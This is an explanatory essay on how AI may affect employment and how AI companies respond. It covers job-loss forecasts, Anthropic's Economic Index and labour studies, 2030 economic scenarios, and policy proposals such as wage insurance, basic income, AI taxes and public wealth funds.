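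If employers replace all 90,000 analysts in the first year, they lay off 60,000, and the other 30,000 leave as they would have anyway. If employers instead cut a third of the posts each year, they can avoid layoffs by not refilling posts when people leave. The slower pace costs the developer $1.8 billion in sales, or $30,000 for each layoff avoided.

Phasing in the model this way doesn't help graduates, because employers hire none of them in any of the three years, the same as if the model had come out all at once. A six-year phase-in would do better, since employers would still have 15,000 openings in the first year. A slow release protects people who already have jobs more than people looking for their first one, and Amodei's best-known forecast is about entry-level jobs.

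Gradual release has a safety advantage too. A fault that appears once in 100,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 test runs. If a small group of early customers gives the model 5,000 tasks a day, the fault should appear about once every 20 days, and the developer may be able to fix it before most customers have the model.

In OpenAI's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman argued more broadly for gradual release because people and institutions adapt better to a series of increasingly capable systems than to one sudden leap. Gradual release lets them see what AI does well and badly, adjust the economy and introduce regulation while the stakes are still fairly low. This is a good argument against building a very powerful model in secret and then releasing it to an unprepared world.

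Gradual release is less reassuring about jobs, because "gradual" can mean either small steps or a slow pace. A company that releases a slightly better model every month may take AI from drafting an analyst's spreadsheets to doing the whole job within a year. The analysts would have no more time to retrain than if the company had released one much better model at the end of the year. They would get earlier warning, but that helps only if they, their employers or the government act on it.

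Competition makes gradual release even less effective. Suppose a rival starts selling an equally good model to everyone after one year. By then, 30,000 analysts have left without being replaced. Over the following year, another 30,000 leave and the remaining 30,000 lose their jobs, so the phase-in still halves the layoffs, from 60,000 to 30,000. If the rival arrives after three months, which is closer to the gaps Amodei describes between American companies, the phase-in prevents only about 7,500 of the 60,000 layoffs.

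Keeping the model inside the company protects the analysts' jobs until a rival releases something similar. But a model that can analyse a bank's accounts can probably also analyse the results of AI experiments, and the developer would have good reason to use it for that. The next model would then arrive sooner, while employers, workers and governments had not seen the current one. If the developer released that next model without restrictions, the analysts, and perhaps other professions at the same time, could face the sudden change that Altman warns against.

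## How the companies measure and forecast job losses

Anthropic tracks AI's effect on work mainly by studying what people ask Claude to do. Its Economic Index, a series of reports that began in 2025, sorts samples of conversations by the kind of work they involve. The index shows where people use AI, but not whether anyone has lost a job because of it. To find that out, the company's economists use government surveys and interviews with employers. They have also built a model of the US economy up to 2030.

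### What the Economic Index counts

The March 2026 edition used a sample of one million conversations, according to The Decoder. They came from the Claude.ai app and from the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. All were from a single week in February (Anthropic, 2026). The company now samples some conversations every day. Anthropic (2026) could therefore show in the June edition, the latest, that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

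Anthropic has Claude classify sampled conversations by answering the same questions about each one, such as whether the purpose is work, education or personal use. The company also matches conversations to O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in about 800 occupations. A match identifies a type of task, not the user's job, so a manager who asks Claude to repair some code adds to the total for programmers. Managers made up 23% of the people who answered Anthropic's survey of Claude users, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions.

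Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little or no further input, for example by telling Claude to translate a document, or by asking for an email and then telling Claude to make it more casual. In augmentation, the person and Claude work on the task together. Augmentation made up 53% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, up from 52% three months earlier, according to PPC Land. Automation is more common among businesses, and a September 2025 Anthropic report classified 77% of their use through the API as automation. PPC Land reports that this share has since dropped sharply, but attributes the drop to a change in how workflows are classified.

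The split also depends on which product people use. A blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If people move from chat to agents, automation will rise even if they ask for the same things.

None of these figures can show job losses. If a bookkeeping firm asks Claude to sort a thousand invoices, the record looks the same whether the firm has kept all its bookkeepers, dismissed some of them, or is new and never hired any. The index also misses work that people do with other companies' AI.

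Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. Ten per cent thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, slightly below the normal rate of job loss in the United States. Respondents worried more about their junior colleagues, and over a third put the chance that one would lose their job above 60%. People who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and security. They may be right, or people who are enthusiastic about AI may delegate more to it. The sample is also far from typical, since about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

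### OpenAI's test of occupational tasks

OpenAI's best-known measure, GDPval, tests what models can do rather than what people use them for. Introduced in September 2025, it contains 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals compare a model's answer with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

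In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human expert in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for its GPT-5.2, and models have improved a great deal since then.

Each GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, whereas an employee often has to work out what a client wants or notice that a document is missing. A score of 71% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 71% of jobs. But a model can save a lot of labour without being reliable. Suppose a task takes a person seven hours, checking the model's answer takes one hour, and the person has to redo 29% of the answers from scratch. The average task then takes about three hours of human work, a saving of more than half. Whether the employer needs fewer people depends on demand for the work.

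### McCrory's evidence on unemployment

Peter McCrory's July 2026 statement that AI had no significant effect on the US labour market rests partly on a paper he published in March with his Anthropic colleague Maxim Massenkoff. The paper introduced observed exposure, which estimates how much of an occupation's work people already do with Claude. A task counts only if a language model could in theory make it at least twice as fast and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Automated use counts in full and augmented use counts half. If workers in an occupation spend 50% of their time on automated tasks, 20% on augmented ones and the rest on tasks nobody uses Claude for, the occupation's exposure is 60%.

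Computer programmers had the highest exposure, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had none. Actual use was far below what was theoretically possible. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered 33%.

Massenkoff and McCrory then used the Current Population Survey, the government survey behind the US unemployment rate, to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with those who had no exposure. They checked whether the gap between the two groups' unemployment rates had changed since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which helps to separate the effects of AI from those of a recession that hits everyone. The change was too small to distinguish from zero.

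The method would probably detect a rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment. That group is a quarter of a labour force of 170 million, or about 42 million people, so one point is more than 400,000. AI could therefore have put 200,000 of them out of work undetected. The method would easily detect a white-collar recession that doubled the group's unemployment from 3% to 6%. It would miss AI's effect if unemployment rose equally in both groups, for example because dismissed office workers stopped eating out and restaurants laid off cooks.

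In July, McCrory repeated the comparison with newer data and again found no relative deterioration (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). He explained this by saying that AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged". There was no occupation in which Claude handled every task, and people with more expertise got better results from it. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

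McCrory's forecast and Amodei's can both be right only if unemployment rises suddenly after a long period of little change. If unemployment is still 4.2% in July 2027, it would have to rise by 5.8 points by May 2030 to reach the bottom of Amodei's 10–20% range. That is nearly 10 million more people out of work in 34 months, or about 290,000 a month.

### The evidence on young workers

Unemployment is a poor measure of what happens to graduates. The survey records an unemployed person's last occupation, so someone who has never had a job doesn't count as an unemployed accountant or programmer. Graduates who give up looking and go back to university don't count as unemployed at all.

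In a 2025 study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen avoided this problem by counting employed people in records from the payroll company ADP. According to Anthropic's March paper, they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 6–16%, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in the government survey. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the most exposed occupations was on average 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. There was no such drop among older workers. The result was barely statistically significant, and surveys often record job changes inaccurately. Some young people who were not hired may have stayed in their existing jobs or taken different ones.

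An October 2025 study of the whole labour market, by researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the think tank Brookings, looks more reassuring. According to Brookings, the shares of workers in occupations with high, medium and low exposure to AI had remained remarkably steady since ChatGPT's release. The share of unemployed people who came from exposed occupations had not risen either.

These studies disagree less than they seem to. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in an occupation and their employment falls by 10%, total employment in it falls by only 0.8%. A study of the whole economy could easily miss that decline, even though it would matter a great deal to the young workers affected.

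The main disagreement is over what caused the fall in junior hiring. The contrast between age groups makes AI a plausible explanation, because junior work is often the easiest to specify and delegate. But employers also cut junior hiring when they expect a slowdown or have recently hired too many people, and firms that want to save money without dismissing anyone tend to stop hiring juniors first.

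### Hiring less without dismissing people

The newest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published on 23 November, for which the company's economists interviewed people at 58 American business customers that use Claude. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the companies that hired less expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned.

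One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another decided it could manage without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) notes that contractors, particularly those abroad, felt the effects early. American unemployment figures would not include contractors abroad who lost work.

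Anthropic chose these companies for variety, and all of them already paid for Claude, so the two-thirds figure can't be generalized to American employers. Managers may also find it easier to tell a supplier about a job they never advertised than about a person they dismissed.

Anthropic's own workforce has changed in a similar way. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of technical hires and that, by August, the AI agents employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%.

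The company also tripled in size in a year, so it may well employ more junior technical staff than before. If it had 100 technical employees, 21 of them junior, and technical staff tripled along with everyone else, it would now have 300, 42 of them junior. Most companies can't triple in size, and an employer with a steady number of technical staff would lose a third of its junior positions if the junior share fell by the same amount.

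Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that outside researchers whom the Guardian interviewed questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's study when the company was about to sell shares. The study does advertise Anthropic's agents, but it is still a useful early example of how a company changes when its staff use AI for almost everything.

### The scenarios for 2030

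*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) models three possible futures for the US economy. McCrory co-wrote the paper, and the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, published it. The most extreme of the three combines growth of 15.4% a year with 11.9% unemployment at the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
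| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on those tasks | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Economic growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
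| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The first four rows are assumptions and the rest are results. The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, who make up 62% of the total, have management, professional, sales and office jobs. Everyone else, such as electricians and cooks, does work that AI doesn't directly affect.

The extreme scenario assumes that by 2030 AI can do half of all tasks in the economy, and that people use it for those tasks 60% of the time. Multiplying the two gives the 30% in the table, which is about half of all cognitive work. AI takes over most of that work completely, so employers need fewer cognitive workers.

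Employers would keep workers if pay fell far enough, but the model assumes that pay closes only half the gap each year, so employers lay them off. Other occupations add jobs because a richer economy needs more builders and nurses, but a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. In the model, a worker's search for a job in the other group of occupations is normally 17% as effective as a search in their own, and only 4% as effective in the extreme scenario. Nearly 14% of all workers lose their jobs to AI, and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026).

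The unemployment figure depends heavily on how quickly pay adjusts, even when the assumptions about AI stay the same. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusts immediately, only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed, but cognitive workers' pay is 42% lower than it would have been without AI. If pay adjusts very slowly, 24% are unemployed and pay is barely reduced. Low unemployment in 2030 would therefore not prove that workers were unharmed. This matters for policy because some of the proposals that accompanied Amodei's June 2026 essay depend on how high unemployment gets.

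Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. They did survey 10,980 American adults about what they expected from AI, and the typical answers implied an economy close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic says in its public guide to the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, that about 10% of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario, which is a share of opinion and not an estimate of how likely that scenario is.

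Economists who reviewed the model disagreed about how realistic it was. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all.

The model also can't be used to test Amodei's fear of lasting displacement. It leaves out advances in robotics, so displaced office workers can always move to physical jobs, and in the long run everyone earns the same wage, which AI typically raises. If AI speeds up the development of robots, as Amodei expects, office workers who retrain as electricians may have to change jobs again, and the model's unemployment figures could be too low.

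### Scoring the May 2025 forecast

Amodei's forecast covers May 2026 to May 2030, so its earliest date has passed. Unemployment has not come close to 10%. It was 4.2% in June 2026, about the same as when he made the forecast.

His forecast about entry-level office jobs has some support. Employment among young workers in exposed occupations appears to have fallen by 6–16%, and most of the Anthropic customers interviewed are hiring less. But that fall is far from half, and nobody has established how much of it AI caused. Landymore's *Bot In Business* reports that when Bloomberg asked Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, whether one of the company's studies supported the forecast, she answered, "We don't know."

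The reasons employers give for layoffs suggest that AI has a small but growing effect. Employers cited AI for 54,836 announced job cuts in 2025, or 5% of the total, and for about 10% of those announced in February 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that longform.social (2026) reproduces. The 2025 cuts equal about 0.03% of the US labour force, so they would barely change the unemployment rate even if every employer gave its true reasons.

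Unemployment has not jumped so far, but how much that should lower confidence in the forecast depends on how one expects the job losses to arrive. Suppose someone gave the forecast a 50% chance and thought the jump was equally likely to come in any month of the four-year period. Only seven of the 48 months have passed, so they should lower their estimate to about 46%. Someone who expected unemployment to climb steadily from 2025 should lower their estimate much further, because the climb should have begun by now.

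Korinek and colleagues' scenarios fit the first view better, since almost all the differences between them appear after 2027. They reasonably claim that the data can't yet rule out any of the three, so Anthropic can't use today's labour market as evidence for the extreme one. Past forecasts also give reason for caution. Anthropic's March paper cites a prominent estimate that about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, most of those jobs had seen healthy growth.

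So far, Amodei's forecast looks wrong if he expected unemployment to rise rapidly, may be right about the direction of entry-level hiring, and is otherwise untested. Unemployment of 4% in May 2030 would not strictly refute a forecast of what "could" happen, but it would show that he had greatly overestimated either how fast AI would improve or how fast employers would use it to replace people.

### What today's labour market implies for the ranking

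Warnings about job losses and about catastrophe both mainly concern AI systems more capable than today's, so the absence of harm so far can't count against one and not the other. The job losses haven't arrived, but AI hasn't caused a pandemic or taken over a country either. McCrory's results therefore don't show that Anthropic is right to worry more about catastrophe.

Anthropic says the extreme scenario in the September model would probably require AI that improves itself, which is also one of the dangers for which its safety framework has a threshold. The model leaves out catastrophic risk. As a forecast of 2030, it is therefore incomplete in the scenario where unemployment is highest, because an economy growing at 15% a year would probably contain the systems that safety researchers fear most.

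Suppose a developer comparing job losses with extinction risk gives the extreme scenario a 20% chance, and thinks that AI of that kind would bring a 5% chance of extinction. If better labour-market data lowered the 20% to 10%, the expected job losses and the expected risk of extinction from those systems would both halve, so their relative size would stay the same. The ranking depends on the 5%, which no employment survey can measure.

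If AI improves more slowly, as in the substantial scenario, unemployment rises by less than a percentage point, but workers still lose almost four percentage points of national income to the owners of capital. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that workers' share, which was already shrinking, hit a record low in the second quarter of 2026. If such AI also carried little risk of catastrophe, a developer could reasonably treat the division of income as the bigger problem.

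## What the companies propose for workers and incomes

In June 2025, a month after Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs, Anthropic began asking outsiders how society should respond. It launched the Economic Futures Program to fund research on AI's economic effects, hold policy conferences in Washington and London, and expand its Economic Index. Funding was small at first. *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company planned 20 to 50 grants of up to $50,000 each, or at most $2.5 million in total.

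### From ideas to recommendations

Four months later, Anthropic published *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), which sorts nine groups of policy ideas by how badly AI might disrupt the labour market. Most of the ideas came from outside economists and think tanks.

| Scenario | Policy ideas |
|---|---|
| Nearly all scenarios | Training grants; tax breaks for keeping and retraining staff; closing corporate tax loopholes; faster permits for data centres and power lines |
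| Moderate: measurable wage declines and job losses | Help for workers displaced by AI; taxes on computing power or AI output |
| Fast-moving: possibly dramatic job losses | National funds with stakes in AI; value-added taxes; new taxes on business wealth |

Anthropic said that none of these proposals was a definitive recommendation and that they didn't necessarily represent its own views. The exception was faster permits, which the company had long argued for and which would also help it build the data centres it needs. But it also thought taxes on AI output deserved serious study, even though they would cut its revenue.

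The Economic Policy Framework of June 2026 turned some of these ideas into recommendations, including training grants and tax incentives for keeping staff. It still listed taxes on AI use and national wealth funds as ideas for further research. Anthropic also replaced the loosely described scenarios with three tiers, each tied to a level of US unemployment.

### The three tiers

| Tier | Main measures | Who would pay | How firmly Anthropic backs them |
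|---|---|---|---|
| 1: about 5% unemployment | Capital accounts, wage insurance, retention tax credits, training grants, easier occupational licensing, job matching | Mostly government, though AI companies could put shares into the accounts | Recommends them now |
| 2: about 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, help for hard-hit industries, monthly payments for people without benefits | Government | Recommends preparing them now |
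| 3: above historical peaks | Long-term income support, possibly including a universal basic income | Government, probably through new taxes | Lists options, but is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for new taxes and redistribution |

Tier 1 roughly describes the present. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that US unemployment was 4.3% when Anthropic published the framework. Anthropic also wants better official statistics, a government unit that tracks AI's effects on jobs, and modern computer systems for unemployment insurance. During the pandemic, many states' old systems took months to carry out emergency benefit extensions and made billions of dollars of improper payments.

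In Tier 2, people who had used up their unemployment benefits would receive monthly payments for basic needs. So would new entrants to the labour market who had searched for some time without finding a job. Graduates usually can't claim unemployment insurance because they haven't worked enough. Tier 1 offers them training and a savings account but no regular income, although Amodei's forecast is mainly about their jobs.

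Anthropic also says that at Tier 2 levels it would support government rules and incentives "that manage the pace of displacement", which would have to apply to every company. This is the closest the framework comes to restricting AI companies themselves, but such rules might not restrict them at all. For example, a limit on how many jobs an employer can replace each year would slow job losses without delaying any model. Waiting until unemployment reaches 10% would also mean that about 8.5 million more people were out of work than at 5%.

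In Tier 3, the government would have to replace the incomes of a large part of the workforce for years. Anthropic suggests gradually moving payments towards the same basic amount for everyone, since it is hard to justify paying a former lawyer more than a former receptionist long after both lost their jobs. It also suggests spending some of the wealth from AI on jobs in teaching, care and community work.

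### Why the unemployment rate is a weak trigger

Anthropic chose unemployment as its main signal because governments measure it regularly and most people understand it. But the rate counts only people without jobs who are looking for work. Suppose unemployment is 5% and 8.5 million Americans then lose their jobs to AI. If they all look for work and find none, unemployment reaches 10%. If 4 million stop looking and 3 million take part-time or badly paid work, only 1.5 million join the unemployed. The rate then rises to 6%, and Tier 2 does not start.

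The framework acknowledges this problem and tells governments to watch wages, underemployment, the share of people in the labour force, and workers' share of national income, but it sets no thresholds for these. A government that wanted to avoid the expense of Tier 2 could therefore cite the one measure that has a threshold.

Job losses that AI didn't cause can also set off the trigger. US unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, during a recession caused by a banking crisis. Longer benefits would have been just as useful then, but rules to slow the spread of AI would have made little sense.

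There is also a wide gap between the upper two tiers. If "historical peaks" refers to the Great Depression, when unemployment was about 25%, Tier 3 would begin only when more than 42 million Americans were out of work. The 10–20% unemployment that Amodei has forecast would not reach that level, nor would the extreme scenario for 2030 in the model Anthropic published. Yet Anthropic reserves its most far-reaching measures for Tier 3, so the framework is least specific about the outcome Amodei has warned about most.

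### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and have to take a worse-paid one. Suppose a worker's pay falls from $80,000 a year to $55,000, and a scheme covers half the gap for two years. The worker gets $12,500 a year from the scheme, or $25,000 in total, which raises their income to $67,500 in each of those years.

The payments start only when someone is back at work, so they encourage people to accept a job sooner. Suppose the worker could instead wait six months for a job paying $65,000, living on unemployment benefits of $450 a week. Over two years without wage insurance, the worker would receive $110,000 by taking the first job and $109,200 by waiting. If wage insurance covers the two years after the job loss, those totals rise to $135,000 and about $120,000. But once the payments stop, a worker who took the first job may earn $10,000 a year less than one who waited.

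The evidence on wage insurance is mixed. The framework cites a 2024 study by Hyman and colleagues of a US federal programme for people who had lost jobs to foreign competition. The programme had an age limit of 50, and workers just old enough to qualify went back to work sooner than those slightly too young. Savings on unemployment benefits and extra income tax together covered the government's costs. Anthropic calls studies from Canada and Germany "less encouraging". The Canadian trial offered displaced workers 75% of the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, but the offer had little effect on how many found work.

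The US programme was also much less generous than the example. It paid at most $10,000 over two years and excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000, so the worker on $55,000 would have received nothing. If wage insurance got that worker back to work six months earlier, the government would save $11,700 in benefits and might collect $6,000 in tax. Together, these would cover a $10,000 payment but not a $25,000 one. Anthropic proposes higher caps and longer payments in Tier 3, so the encouraging American result may not apply. Wage insurance also does not help if AI has eliminated the $55,000 job too.

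### Keeping and retraining workers

Retention tax credits would reward companies that adopt AI but move their staff into substantially different jobs instead of dismissing them. The credit has to be large to change an employer's decision. If a bookkeeper costs $70,000 a year and an AI system that does the same work costs $20,000, an employer who gives up a $10,000 credit still saves $40,000 by dismissing the bookkeeper. The credit works best where AI saves little money, and some of the money goes to employers who would have kept their staff anyway.

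Anthropic warns that such credits can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. Amodei thinks governments should "readily accept" these costs, because AI will probably make the economy productive enough to afford them. This is reasonable if the aim is to gain time, but it depends on productivity rising before the job losses become permanent.

Training grants have a longer track record. The October 2025 list included a proposal from the think tank American Compass to pay employers about $10,000 a year for each formal trainee position. According to the framework, traditional government retraining has had mixed results, but short programmes linked to particular employers and industries have significantly raised participants' incomes. These programmes succeed partly by choosing occupations where employers are hiring, and such occupations become harder to find if AI affects many of them at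 once.

### Capital accounts and basic income

A capital account gives each person investments that grow until they need the money. The US government already provides such accounts for some newborns. Anthropic wants to extend them to young adults and workers in occupations exposed to AI, and eventually to everyone of working age. People could spend the money on retraining or moving to a new city. According to the company's summary, published with Amodei's June essay, the existing accounts can hold only index funds, which spread money across many companies. Anthropic would also allow shares in AI companies.

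Accounts opened now would do little for someone who loses a job in 2030. At 7% a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,310 in four years and $3,380 in eighteen. Anthropic concedes that the accounts grow too slowly to make up for permanent job losses that come soon. AI shares could do better, since they should rise most if AI replaces many workers. They would do worse if AI disappointed investors and the resulting crash caused a recession, because people would lose their savings and their jobs at the same time.

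A universal basic income pays everyone a regular amount whether or not they work. The best-known recent American trial, which Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group $50 a month. Those who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were about two percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. Most did not stop working, contrary to a common objection to cash payments.

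It does not show how people would live if there were few jobs to go back to. The participants knew the payments would end, and everyone around them still expected to work. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) invites longer trials with payments large enough to live on. Researchers would measure family stability, civic participation and how people spend their time, as well as employment. These measures are closer to the question of purpose, which Amodei considers more important than income.

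Cost is a bigger obstacle to a universal basic income than idleness. Paying $1,000 a month to 265 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, more than half of current federal revenue. Taxes could recover some of that from people who don't need it, but the country would still need a huge new source of revenue.

### Taxing capital and AI

Job losses would also reduce tax revenue, because the United States taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. Suppose the rates are 30% and 15%. If workers receive $60 of every $100 the economy produces, the government collects $24. If workers receive $45, the government collects $21.75. The economy would then have to grow by about 10% to restore the lost revenue, and by more to pay for any new benefits.

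Anthropic's possible remedies for Tier 3 include a higher tax on capital gains, the profit people make when they sell shares or other assets. Another is a levy on AI use, based on a company's revenue, the computing power it uses, or the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) its models process. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood think a token tax could work while people are still the main buyers of AI services. They argue that governments might have to tax computing hardware instead if AI systems came to use most of the economy's resources.

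These taxes could slow useful investment, and AI companies might not bear the cost. A developer could respond to a 10% levy by raising its prices 10%, which would pass the tax on to customers such as a hospital that uses AI to read scans. According to Anthropic's research agenda, there is little evidence on who would end up paying.

Anthropic said it was "ready and willing to pay our fair share", and Amodei suggested taxes on "relevant companies" as one way to fund a basic income. But the company has not proposed a rate or a date, and its framework leaves new taxes to a tier that may never apply. Huamani's report nonetheless carried a headline that Anthropic had proposed taxing itself.

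### What Anthropic has committed and paid

Anthropic's budget for the problem has grown from at most $2.5 million in planned grants to $10 million in October 2025 and $350 million in June 2026. The $200 million research fund mainly supports projects costing $5–30 million, enough for roughly 7 to 40 of them. It won't directly fund projects below $1 million. Universities, research institutes and nonprofits with experience of large field experiments can apply, but individuals can't on their own.

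Anthropic says it set a high minimum grant because it thinks big trials will have more impact and because it found many small grants difficult to manage. One idea for a big trial is a "fire drill" in which a state rapidly expands a training programme to see whether it would cope with mass layoffs. A $50,000 grant would be too small to fund this. However, the minimum excludes small worker groups unless they join a larger project.

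In late November 2026, five months after Anthropic promised the $200 million, its *Economic Futures* page described the fund's priorities but named no recipients. The company may have awarded grants without announcing them, but there was no public record of how much it had paid out.

The $150 million fellowship, Claude Corps, was due to start sooner. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is spending $150M to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits*, reported that the first group would start in October and that the programme would place 1,000 people at nonprofits for a year on $85,000 each. Salaries would total $85 million. Anthropic pays for the programme, and CodePath, a nonprofit that teaches technical skills, employs and trains the fellows.

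The fellows don't need a college degree, and they get a well-paid first job of the kind AI may be making scarcer. But they also spend the year helping nonprofits use Claude. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) includes the criticism that "the fox can't guard the henhouse" in its headline. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, gives $50 million to 163 community nonprofits and leaves them free to use any company's products, or none (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

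Anthropic made a much larger promise in October, shortly before it sold shares to the public. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve. At the $965 billion valuation in Gamboa's headline, those shares would be worth about $48 billion. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic says the fund could be used to respond to job losses, including through direct payments to groups of people, but it hasn't reserved any of the money for that purpose. The company also owns the fund outright, so the public has no legal claim on it.

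### How the money compares with safety spending and with need

These sums are hard to compare with spending on safety because Anthropic does its safety research in-house, where the work also has commercial value. A rough comparison is possible because Anthropic moved 100 or more technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards in November. If each costs $1 million a year, that move redirects at least $100 million a year, half the size of the research fund. Spending on workers would be far larger than either amount, but only if Anthropic put a large part of the $48 billion in shares toward it.

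The cost of Tier 2 is easier to estimate. If unemployment rose from 5% to 10%, paying each of the extra 8.5 million unemployed people $450 a week for a year would cost about $200 billion. Anthropic's $350 million would cover 15 hours of those payments. The shares would cover about three months, assuming the fund could sell them all without lowering the price.

Anthropic doesn't intend the research fund to pay benefits, so comparing its size with the bill isn't a fair way to judge its value. A trial that made a $200 billion programme just 1% more effective would be worth $2 billion a year. The same estimate does show that some earlier ideas were too small. The October 2025 list included about $700 million a year in aid for displaced workers, an amount that could increase. Divided among 8.5 million people, the initial sum would be $82 each.

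### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI addressed the subject later and more sceptically. In June 2025, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the company had seen no evidence that employers were replacing entry-level workers wholesale, according to Albergotti. By April 2026, OpenAI was proposing a new social contract. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* has eleven ideas for the economy and nine for safety and public oversight.

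The Decoder reports that OpenAI's economic ideas include higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings, and trials of a four-day week without a pay cut. People who work 32 hours instead of 40 have to produce 25% more per hour to maintain output. If AI makes that possible, a shorter week could spread the remaining work among more people. But an employer could use the same productivity gain to cut a fifth of its staff, so the proposal depends on workers having enough influence to secure shorter hours instead.

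OpenAI would also give workers formal input into how their employers use AI and let them keep health insurance and pensions when they change jobs. Its safety net would expand automatically once disruption passed certain thresholds. This could be faster than Anthropic's approach if Congress agreed on the rules in advance, although OpenAI's summary doesn't suggest any figures.

Anthropic recommends particular measures for the first two tiers, while OpenAI presents all 20 of its ideas as a starting point. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls them "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000. OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by June and was still reviewing possible grant recipients.

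The OpenAI Foundation has since committed far more. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba announced an initial $250 million for measuring AI's effects, supporting workers, and testing new ways to share wealth. They also want to fund work in poorer countries, and expected to announce the first projects by the end of the year. The $250 million is 1% of the $25 billion the foundation promised in October 2025 for health research and protection against AI's risks, though the amount for safety can't be determined from that total.

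### Giving the public a share

OpenAI's plan for a national wealth fund has attracted the most political interest. Altman suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to a US sovereign fund, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a* (Moon, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half. President Trump has also discussed public stakes with the industry, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that no legal mechanism existed.

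At valuations of $850 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic, 5% of both companies would be worth about $270 for each American, and half would be worth about $2,700. Neither amount is close to a year's salary, although the shares could become much more valuable if AI took over a large part of the economy. Unlike Anthropic's fund, even the smaller stake would belong to a public body, so the company couldn't later decide to spend the money on something else.

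Elon Musk promised to give one share of SpaceX to every child in America next year, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). Families would receive the share whether or not they had lost a job to AI.

### Google and Microsoft

Google and Microsoft have put their money mainly into training. In July 2025, Microsoft promised $4 billion in cash and technology over five years to schools, colleges and nonprofits that teach people to use AI. Google followed in August with $1 billion over three years for AI education at American universities. Both programmes treat job loss largely as a shortage of skills, and neither would provide an income for people if AI could also do the work they had retrained for. They also introduce future workers to the companies' products.

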